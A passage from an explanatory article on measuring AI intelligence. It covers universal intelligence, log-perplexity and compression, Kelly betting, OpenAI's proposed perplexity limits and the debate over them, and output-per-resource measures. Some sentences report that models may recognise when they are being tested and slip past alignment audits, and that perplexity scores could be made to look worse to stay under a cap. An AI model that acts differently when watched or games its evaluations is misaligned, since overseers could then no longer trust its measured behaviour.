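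Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that even AIXI is guaranteed the top score only if the test uses the same language as AIXI. An AIXI built on a different language can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also found that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a language in which that policy scores almost the maximum.

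Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. A suitable language gives this environment a very large weight. An AIXI built on that language will then keep to the policy unless the reward it expects from doing so is already close to zero, so it never learns that departing wouldn't have ended its rewards. Prediction is less vulnerable to the choice of language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the language alters the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. A predictor sees the right answer after each guess, but an agent doesn't see what would have followed from an action it avoided.

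The usual reply is that a test should use a natural language rather than a rigged one, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller looked for a stable distribution over languages that simulate one another at random, with shorter translators more likely, and showed that none exists. Another idea is to allow only languages with short translators to and from a standard language, but then someone has to choose the standard. This rule might also still allow bad languages. In Leike and Hutter's construction, a language needs only ten extra bits to run the ordinary one, yet it makes AIXI follow a fixed policy whenever AIXI expects that policy to earn more than a thousandth of the maximum.

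Hibbard proposed making the set of environments finite by writing them in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic and setting a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum stops one very short program from dominating the score. The maximum makes it possible to give longer programs more weight than shorter ones, which Hibbard thought might be right because they are harder environments.

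Legg and Hutter had already pointed out that complexity is not the same as difficulty, since a complex environment that always gives the maximum reward is easy. But their weights give most practical tasks almost no influence on the score. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe can add at most 2^(−100), and in a minimal language nearly every job that people give to AI systems would take far more than 100 bits. Hibbard's version could give such jobs a noticeable weight, but only by letting people decide which environments count.

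### Why equal weights do not work

If every environment is weighted equally, all agents get the same average score. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorems. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

In a simple prediction task, an agent sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones, and earns 1 if it predicts the third correctly. The eight possible strings have equal weight. An agent that expects the last digit to repeat will predict 0 after 00, which is right for 000 and wrong for 001. The same happens with the other three beginnings, so it averages one half. An agent that expects the opposite also averages one half, as does one that tosses a coin. Longer experience doesn't help, because even after a million zeros, a zero and a one are equally likely to come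 next if all strings have equal weight.

Hibbard proved a similar result for agents that act. If the environments are all the machines of a given size that never repeat a state, and each has the same weight, every agent's expected reward is exactly the average of the possible rewards. Hibbard argued that the physical universe never repeats a state either, because some irreversible process is always under way.

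We could avoid weights by ranking one agent above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A ranked above B under that rule in the table of three systems near the start of this article. Leike and Hutter proved that the rule never ranks one agent above another when it covers all computable environments. For either of two policies that differ, some environment gives it the maximum reward from the point where they first act differently and gives the other nothing. The partial ordering that Yudkowsky was willing to accept would therefore be empty if it had to cover every computable environment.

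A useful ranking has to give some environments more weight than others. Legg and Hutter responded to the no-free-lunch theorems by pointing out that they had never weighted environments equally. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argued that one general bias towards simplicity is enough for an algorithm to succeed on every problem with some structure.

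In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the effort to judge decisions across a wide range of environments, as statistical decision theory also does. But they know of no serious reason to think that simple environments are more likely than complex ones, and note that the universe contains both, from elementary particles to galaxies. This seems a fair criticism of the exact weights. It is less damaging to the general assumption that the world is regular, because nobody could learn from experience without some such assumption.

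*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies another assumption, that performance in very different environments can be compared and added up. Capping each environment's total reward at 1 makes the addition possible, but it doesn't show that a perfect score in a maze is worth as much as one in a market.

### A test that computers can run

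Υ is uncomputable because Kolmogorov complexity is. Legg and Hutter did not regard this as a flaw in a definition, and compared Υ to the definition of randomness. A sequence is random if it has no pattern of any kind. Nobody can check this completely, but statisticians still test for particular patterns. If those tests defined randomness, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all.

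Legg and Veness (2011) turned the definition into a test called AIQ in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The test generates programs at random, runs each one as an environment, and averages the agent's rewards. Short programs are more likely to be generated, so they automatically get more weight, without anyone having to find the shortest program for each environment.

The programs were in BF, a minimal language with eight symbols, to which Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, the program read the agent's recent actions and produced an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. They ran every remaining program twice, once with the sign of its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

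They tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. After 100,000 cycles per program, the agents finished in this order, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Random | Ignores everything, and scores 0 |
| Freq | Usually picks the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns the value of each action in each situation |
| Q(λ) | A more general form of Q(0) |
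| HLQ(λ) | Like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Builds a model of the environment and plans with it, as an approximation of AIXI |

Legg and Veness expected this order. The scores fell with fewer cycles, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly. Giving it more search for each decision consistently raised its score, but letting it build larger models helped only up to a point.

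The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or the layout of the output. This is some evidence that the choice of language matters less in practice than the theorems allow, but all the variants closely resembled BF. Many of the environments were also very simple. About 20% of the programs sampled for one agent had ten symbols or fewer, even though the sampling method favoured longer ones. The experiment shows that the definition can sensibly rank simple learning algorithms, but not how a modern language model would rank.

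### Work since 2025

Researchers still use Υ as a theoretical reference point. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), who include Legg and Hutter, use it in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* to describe a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI. They say they don't mean this literally, and their working definitions compare AI with people instead. For instance, a superintelligence should outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years. They concede that the choice of language may matter in practice, and that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in ours. One remedy they mention is to give more weight to tasks of current or future human interest.

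*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a score between 0 and 1. This makes the total easy to compute and to compare with energy use, but it brings back the problem of choosing which tasks to include.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, handles the choice of language differently, using a language model as the reference machine. Patterns familiar to people should already be simple for a model trained on human writing. The test, C-test ONE, revives Hernández-Orallo's 1998 test of letter sequences. A system sees the start of a sequence, such as the first letters of the chemical symbols in order (H, H, L, B, B, C), and must give the next five terms.

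The difficulty of a question depends on the cheapest hint that enables the reference model to continue the sequence:

difficulty = bits in the hint + log₂(tokens the model processes)

Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The number of bits in a hint measures how improbable the hint is under the model, given the sequence. If a hint has 20 bits and the model processes 1,024 tokens, the difficulty is 20 + log₂(1,024) = 30 bits. Including the running time makes this kind of complexity computable, although the search for hints may miss the one that gives the lowest difficulty. The formula measures how hard the solution is to find, whereas Legg and Hutter's weights depend on how complex the environment is.

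An AI system invents the rule before generating the sequence, so the test can include questions that no current model can answer. Of 151 candidate questions, 51 passed every check with the small model Qwen3-14B as the reference. Twelve models took the test, and their success rates were lower on harder questions (rank correlation −0.79). The best performer, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a fitted success rate that fell to one third at a difficulty of 190 bits, and the hardest question was rated at 380 bits.

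Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with other reference models, which gives a practical check on the theorems about language. These are the difficulties, in bits, at which six of the models fell to a one-third success rate:

| Model tested | Qwen3-14B as reference | Phi-4 as reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 190 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 182 | 177 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 171 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 165 | 174 |
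| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 105 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94 | 125 |

The top two keep their places, but Fable overtakes Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Flash-Lite overtakes Haiku. Some of these changes may be noise, because only 38 questions passed the checks with Phi-4, and Opus and Fable used a fallback to reduce refusals. Still, the reference model seems to affect close comparisons much more than large gaps. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the test covers less than Υ. The questions are in English, draw mostly on Western culture, and involve only sequences, so they don't test whether a system can explore an environment or act in one.

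### Thinking time and outside rewards

Υ does not account for how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter left this out deliberately, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They accepted that an impossibly large table of precomputed answers could earn a high score, since they were concerned with what a system can do. In Leike and Hutter's version of the measure, a program can come as close as anyone likes to AIXI's score by memorising enough of AIXI's early moves. Yudkowsky wanted the definition to include efficiency, which would count heavily against a table of precomputed answers.

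The measure also applies only to agents that try to earn the rewards they are offered. Like other tests that assign a goal, it therefore cannot be used to score natural selection or an economy. Legg and Hutter noted that an animal may score low because it failed to work out what the task was, rather than because it couldn't do it. The agent also must not control its own rewards, because it could then give itself the maximum and ignore the task.

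A low score can even be a sign of great ability. Leike and Hutter describe a variant of AIXI that plans just as well but tries to minimize its reward. Minimizing reward is as hard as maximizing it, yet this variant has a lower Υ than an agent that acts at random.

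## Measuring prediction in bits

The variant of AIXI that minimises its reward scores badly on universal intelligence only because the test measures how much reward an agent collects. Tests of prediction mostly avoid this problem because they need neither rewards nor goals. The system assigns a probability to each possible next event, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the event that happens.

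### From surprise to file size

After each token of a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that might follow. Log-perplexity is the model's average surprise at the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token, given the tokens before it)

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the tokens of a three-token text. In base-2 logarithms the surprises are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the log-perplexity, their average, is 2 bits per token. Perplexity is 2², or 4, so the model was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. AI developers more often use natural logarithms, which turn the 2 bits into 1.39 nats but leave the perplexity at 4. They also call log-perplexity "loss", because pretraining is designed to reduce it.

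The total surprise also determines how small a file the text will fit into. A method called arithmetic coding starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first token a slice as wide as its probability. It then divides the chosen slice in the same way for each later token. In the example, the slice narrows from 1/2 to 1/8 to 1/64, and specifying a slice that narrow takes 6 bits, the same as the total surprise. If the vocabulary had eight tokens and the coder made no predictions, each token would take 3 bits and the whole text 9. To recover the text, the receiver runs the same model and follows the same slices. Better predictions leave wider slices and therefore shorter files. However, the file doesn't include the model, and a modern model is much larger than most texts anyone would want to compress.

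### What a bit is worth to a bettor

John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, gave this score an economic meaning in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). Imagine a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and a bookmaker who offers even odds, so that a winning dollar returns two. Betting everything on heads every time gives the highest expected wealth, but the first tails wipes the bettor out. Kelly looked instead for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If the bettor stakes a fraction f of their money on heads each time, the average growth in bits per bet is:

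G = 0.6 × log₂(1 + f) + 0.4 × log₂(1 − f)

G is largest at f = 0.2. Wealth then rises by 20% after heads and falls by 20% after tails, so G = 0.6 × 0.263 − 0.4 × 0.322 = 0.029 bits. At that rate, the bettor's money grows by about 2% per bet and doubles roughly every 34 bets. Staking half the money each time gives −0.049 bits, so the bettor gradually loses their money even though the odds are in their favour.

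Staking 20% on heads has the same effect as dividing all the money between the two sides, 60% on heads and 40% on tails. Each dollar then becomes $1.20 or $0.80, which is twice the probability the bettor gave to what happened. So for a bettor who divides their money according to their beliefs, growth is 1 bit minus their average surprise:

| Believed chance of heads | Net stake on heads | Average surprise | Growth per bet |
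|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nothing | 1.000 bits | 0 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.971 bits | 0.029 bits |
| 70% | 40% | 1.004 bits | −0.004 bits |

The last two bettors differ by 0.033 bits in both surprise and growth. After 100 bets, the one with the accurate belief will typically have almost ten times as much money as the overconfident one. The gap is the same at any odds, because changing the payouts changes both bettors' growth by the same amount.

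Kelly's bettor in effect maximises expected utility, where utility is the logarithm of wealth. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that people with a different attitude to risk have no reason to bet this way. For AI, the more serious limitation is that a prediction only makes money if somebody will take the bet. A model may be excellent at guessing where programmers put their line breaks, but nobody will bet on that. Log-perplexity still counts a bit saved on line breaks the same as a bit saved on whether the program works.

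### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki's post for OpenAI starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. In his simplified account, developers train a compressor on a huge body of text, then use prompting and further training to draw out abilities it already has. He expects most of the surprising new abilities to come from the first step, pretraining. Benchmarks become less informative as models improve (GPT-4 had largely mastered the ones used for GPT-3), but he thinks progress in pretraining will remain informative.

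OpenAI measures this progress on code from its own codebase that the models have not trained on, which Hindustan Times describes as a fixed snapshot. Pachocki associates particular abilities with three levels:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 0.37 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 0.40 | Productive reasoning in writing |
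| The first to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 0.47 | Solving open problems |

The probabilities are geometric averages, calculated assuming natural logarithms, so the first is e^(−0.99). If the logarithms were base 2, the probabilities would be 0.50, 0.53 and 0.59.

An improvement from 0.37 to 0.47 compounds with each token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the difference of 0.23 per token adds up to 23, so the newest of the three models assigns the correct passage a probability e²³, or about ten billion, times as high as GPT-3.5 does. The newest model's compressed file would be 23% smaller.

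Pachocki emphasises that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which level. He expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, where a model would give the right token a probability of about one half, but he does not know what they will be. He also expects the usual alignment audits to work less well in that range, as models get better at recognising when someone is testing them.

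He considers the problem urgent because of what happened in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to the model at 0.76, solutions began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and that progress on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

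He therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models at the next level by the time anyone first uses such a model. He proposes limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each limit would have a concrete condition for exceeding it, such as having a successor to today's practice of monitoring what models write while they reason.

The post gives four weaknesses of the measure. Laboratories use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, which makes their scores hard to compare. Log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't capture advances made outside pretraining, most notably written reasoning. And its lowest achievable value is unknown, since some of what programmers write is unpredictable even in principle.

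Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to say how much progress a given drop represents. Going from 0.99 to 0.76 on OpenAI's code removed 59% of the avoidable surprise if the floor is 0.60, but only a third if the floor is 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to go with larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. If he is right, equally spaced limits would not allow equal amounts of progress.

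### The steep fall in 2026

OpenAI's log-perplexity figures fell much faster in 2026 than before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures, excluding OpenAI's internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the acceleration at between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

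This could be the start of AI speeding up its own development, or it could have a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and trained several larger models in quick succession. The commenter doesn't claim to know this is right, but considers it the hypothesis that alternatives must improve on. Pachocki's explanation is fairly close. He attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

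The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test data is small. Testing on code could create such an artefact, because if recent models trained on more code, they would improve at predicting code faster than at everything else.

Ivanov tested part of this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models whose weights anyone can download. He measured their log-perplexity on web pages, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The three scores were strongly correlated, and his main result, a comparison with benchmark scores, hardly changed with the choice of text. This makes the explanation based on code less likely, though it does not rule out a problem in OpenAI's data.

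On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's curve was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

### Comparing one laboratory with another

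We can compare the shapes of these two curves but not their heights. Kaplan explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

The units differ because each laboratory has its own tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte text equally well, each with a total surprisal of 250 in natural-log units. If the first model's tokeniser cuts the text into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.00. If the second model's tokeniser cuts it into 200 longer tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.25, so the second model looks much worse although it predicts just as well. Lambert warns in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that a developer can lower perplexity just by changing the vocabulary size.

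This may affect OpenAI's curve too. GPT-4o introduced a new tokeniser with a larger vocabulary, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph does not correct for the change. Larger vocabularies usually produce fewer, longer tokens, so an uncorrected switch would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokeniser change could explain the fall in 2026 only if OpenAI switched again.

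Dividing the total surprise by the number of bytes instead of tokens fixes this part of the problem. Both models in the example then score 0.36 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggested that laboratories will probably be compared this way in future. In his full statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, he supports OpenAI's initiative and provides a direct comparison, although news coverage presented him as an objector. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data with OpenAI's permission. The model uses the same tokeniser and scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

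Measuring in bits per byte doesn't solve the problem of finding fair test data. OpenAI's private code suits OpenAI's models, which may have trained on similar code, and other laboratories cannot normally use it. A public text would be fair at first, but it would soon end up in everybody's training data. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the private code a special case and said the industry will need other datasets.

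### Confidence and accuracy

PYMNTS reports a different objection from researchers at Google DeepMind, that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) argues mathematically that if a model of the kind it studies predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it predicts wrongly but with very low perplexity. The paper also finds that the more accurate of two models doesn't always have the lower perplexity. A more confident model scores better only if its accuracy is correspondingly higher.

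In a hypothetical test, two models answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 every time. The second gives it 0.95 on nine questions and 0.30 on the tenth.

| Model | Questions where the right answer is its favourite | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 of 10 | 0.86 bits |
| Bold | 9 of 10 | 0.24 bits |

Which model is better depends on how people use it. A bettor at even odds would make more money with the bold model, because it is nearly certain when it is right and not far off when it is wrong. Someone who always takes the model's most probable answer would do better with the cautious one. Most users of AI systems see an answer rather than a set of probabilities, so they are closer to the second case.

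### When better prediction meant higher test scores

For several years these theoretical exceptions did not matter much in practice. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues tested about thirty base models from different organisations on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They also measured how well each model compressed recent text from the same areas, using bits per character to avoid the problem of tokenisers. In each area, the correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was about −0.95, so models that needed fewer bits almost always scored higher.

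The study used benchmark questions to test models that had little or no training beyond pretraining. Since then, developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. One result is that models write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

Reasoning can raise a model's ability without lowering its perplexity because the perplexity test doesn't include the steps a model would write before answering. Suppose a text contains the calculation 47 × 38 = 1,786. The test measures the probability the base model gives to "1,786" straight after the equals sign. If that probability is 5%, the surprise is 4.3 bits. A model that first writes 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 8 = 376 may then give the right answer a probability of 95%, which lowers the surprise to less than a tenth of a bit, but the test would still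 record 4.3 bits.

Kaplan compared the published losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

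Between GPT-4o and o3, log-perplexity fell by 0.002 and capability rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but its capability score is well below those of o1 and o3. A log-perplexity limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

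Pachocki can reply that reasoning depended on pretraining. By his account, GPT-4's skill at reasoning in writing led OpenAI to develop the later reasoning models, and a much weaker compressor might have gained little from the same training. This is plausible, and it would make log-perplexity a guide to what further training can achieve. But a regulator would need to know how much training has already achieved, and the four models in the table show that log-perplexity can be a poor guide to that.

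### How much progress the measure misses

Ivanov estimated the size of the gap from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted their scores on the Epoch index to two things, the log-perplexity of the base model (adjusted for tokenisers) and the release date:

score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The coefficient c is the yearly improvement among models whose base models predict equally well, estimated at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace would remain if log-perplexity stopped falling. The interval for that share runs from 35% to 75%.

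Taken at face value, this means that a cap on log-perplexity could at best slow progress by about half. Ivanov points out that the finding may not apply to the leading closed models, or to a world with such a cap. Developers who could no longer improve pretraining would have a strong reason to work harder on everything else. Lorica reports that Anthropic raised the same concern and also warned that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

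A cap would also give developers a reason to make their scores look worse. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Because it gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. An inspector would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. A test of prediction therefore requires the system to report its best estimates of the probabilities, even though it doesn't require a goal.

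Recent gains in prediction and ability also came at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared, but the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed then. Mowshowitz observes that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. In 2026, log-perplexity began to fall steeply, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index showed a matching change in trend.

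METR researchers have suggested an explanation, which Techkoll describes as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. Models differ in how well they predict and in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. The capability indexes allow models to write a lot, so they reflect both. An index could rise steadily even if gains from writing more came quickly while prediction improved slowly, and the balance later shifted. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study fits this idea. It allows five attempts at writing working code, with no outside tools, and it showed no acceleration when reasoning models arrived.

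### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests score predictions about events, such as elections and economic figures, instead of predictions about text. A system can search for information and reason for any length of time before it gives a probability, so the score reflects the whole system and not just the base model. Because the questions are about the future, the answers can't be in the training data.

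AI systems have recently caught up with very good human forecasters. They took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), and no AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a separate comparison on questions from May to August, in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small that spring, but it was 20 points a year before that.

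Metaculus normally scores one forecaster against another by taking the difference between the natural logarithms of their probabilities and multiplying by 100. If these points work the same way, the old gap of 20 means that the professionals gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, on a geometric average, and the new gap means they gave it 0.3% more. By Kelly's argument, the professionals' wealth in a betting contest against the bots would have grown about 22% faster per question with the first gap, but only about 0.3% faster with the second.

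Forecasting contests test a narrower range of abilities than people want from AI. Each question must have a clear answer within a reasonable time, and a system that correctly forecasts a bridge's collapse may be unable to design a better bridge. A system can also score well by repeating what others think, such as by copying the odds on a betting market. Kelly's arithmetic gives a way to check for this. If the bookmaker takes no cut, a bettor's growth equals the bookmaker's average surprise minus the bettor's own. A bettor who copies the odds has the same average surprise as the bookmaker, so they make no money however accurate the odds are.

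## Counting the resources used

A forecasting bot that reads the news for an hour before answering gets the same score as one that gives the same answer in a second. Optimisation power also ignores effort, which is why Hanson asked in October 2008 how it differs from wealth and power. A rich but unintelligent person can also bring about things that would hardly ever happen by chance. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys a phone benefits from its engineers' work without designing one.

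Yudkowsky had already suggested dividing a system's optimisation power by the resources it used, in *Optimization* that September. In the comments, he defined optimisation power as the ability to shape the world, and intelligence as the efficient use of time, computing, memory, senses and limbs to do so. People who lose their limbs become less powerful, but if they can still shape the world as they wish, they must be very intelligent.

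A measure of intelligence clearly needs to account for the resources used. Tim Tyler, a commenter, noted that if we ignore time, resources and the number of attempts, the best method is usually to try everything. Natural selection would also seem highly intelligent, because it produced butterflies, which no engineer can yet build. But according to *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, it had 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. Yudkowsky was confident that human engineers would do far better with the same time and number of experiments.

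Dividing by the resources used also treats computing as an input rather than as a measure of intelligence. Yudkowsky once heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint that people count lines of code as produced when they should count them as spent. Legal thresholds based on the number of operations used in training have the same weakness, because they measure what went into a model.

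### Why the ratio fails

Yudkowsky's own example shows the problem with dividing optimisation by the resources used. Two minds work in the same domain with the same utility function. The first gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion operations, and the second gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed.

A comparison with blind search, which tries random options until one is good enough, supports him. If each try succeeds with probability p, the search takes 1/p tries on average, as Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) explain in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. A 40-bit result has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, so blind search needs about a trillion tries. An 80-bit result needs about a trillion times as many. If each try costs one operation, the two minds compare like this:

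| | First mind | Second mind |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power | 40 bits | 80 bits |
| Operations used | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹² |
| Bits per trillion operations | 40 | 40 |
| Operations blind search would need | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Saving over blind search | 1.1 times | 600 billion times |

The first mind may be doing nothing cleverer than guessing.

The ratio can also change when the program stays the same and only its budget changes. If a blind searcher's budget rises from 2⁴⁰ operations to 2⁸⁰, its result improves from about 40 bits to about 80, but its bits per operation fall by a factor of roughly 550 billion. A program that picks one option at random and stops has the highest ratio. It averages about 1.4 bits, as we saw earlier, and if its pick takes one operation, its ratio is some 35 billion times that of either mind.

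Dividing bits by resources makes sense if twice the resources give twice the bits, but in blind search each doubling adds just one bit. How closely real problems resemble blind search is disputed. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes three positions. According to one, most interesting tasks need exponentially more computing for steady gains, so millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one copy would. According to the most optimistic, human evolution suggests otherwise, because getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

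One fix is to subtract the logarithm of the number of operations instead of dividing by that number. The first mind then scores 40 − 39.9, or about 0.1 bits, and the second scores 80 − 40.9, or about 39 bits. Chis-Ciure and Levin's comparison of organisms with random walks uses the same principle.

However, blind search is a fair yardstick only if the problem has no structure to exploit. In a comment on *Optimization*, Shane Legg observed that a tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if a smooth slope leads to it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slopes lead away from it. Another commenter hoped to convert hard problems into equivalent easy ones before comparing them. Legg replied that we could list the options from best to worst and pick the first, but making that list would already solve the problem.

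Yudkowsky agreed that some spaces are easier to search, but he saw no absolute scale of easiness except the one based on random selection. Natural selection moves along a smooth slope in small steps, whereas a person can calculate where the slope leads and jump there. We therefore can't tell how much of the second mind's saving of 600 billion is due to the mind and how much is due to an easy problem.

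### Output as a function of inputs

Hanson's alternative was to describe how output changes with each input and each feature of the system. For an AI system, this means running it at several budgets and plotting the results. Suppose systems X and Y have these scores out of 100:

| Budget per task | X | Y | X, points per dollar | Y, points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
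| $100 | 60 | 80 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Measured in points per dollar, X is better at $1 and Y is better at $100, and both look much worse at $100 than at $1. The marginal product, or the points gained per extra dollar, is more useful to a buyer. Between $1 and $100, X gains 10 points, or about 0.1 per extra dollar, and Y gains 50, or about 0.5. Someone who spends $1 a task on Y therefore has good reason to spend more, while someone who uses X has much less reason to.

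If each system's score rises by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in spending, both score 55 at $10. X is better below that budget, and Y is better above it. To call either one more intelligent overall, we would have to choose a budget or a set of weights for different budgets. A system that scored 20 at $1 and 40 at $100 would rank below both. This is a partial ordering, like the one for the route-planning and translation scores at the start of this article, but here it arises from a single task.

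A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* also argued that there was no basis for comparing Yudkowsky's two minds, because nobody had said what either would do with the other's budget. The reader suggested that the ability to benefit from extra resources might be one dimension of intelligence.

Even random search has a curve of this kind. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent that drew options at random from a million and was more likely to accept better ones. As they made it more selective, it searched longer and reached higher utility, but the gains shrank. They note that the number of options makes no difference, provided the proportion of good ones stays the same.

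Yudkowsky questioned whether using a partial derivative was much less naive than dividing total output by total resources. He wrote that a partial derivative is also a division, but of marginal output by marginal resources.

Marginal product is a better measure than the ratio of output to spending for someone deciding whether to spend another dollar, because it applies only to that dollar and assumes nothing about the rest of the curve. But as a score for a whole system, a single marginal product is no better than a single ratio. It is zero both for a system that gets every question right on any budget and for one that gets every question wrong. An economist would need to keep the whole curve of performance against spending, which can't be reduced to one number.

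Yudkowsky was prepared to settle for a partial ordering that ranks minds by how well they perform with the same resources. Cost curves give this ordering, since one system ranks above another if it does at least as well at every budget and better at some. On this point, the two men disagreed less than their argument suggests.

### Which feature is the intelligence

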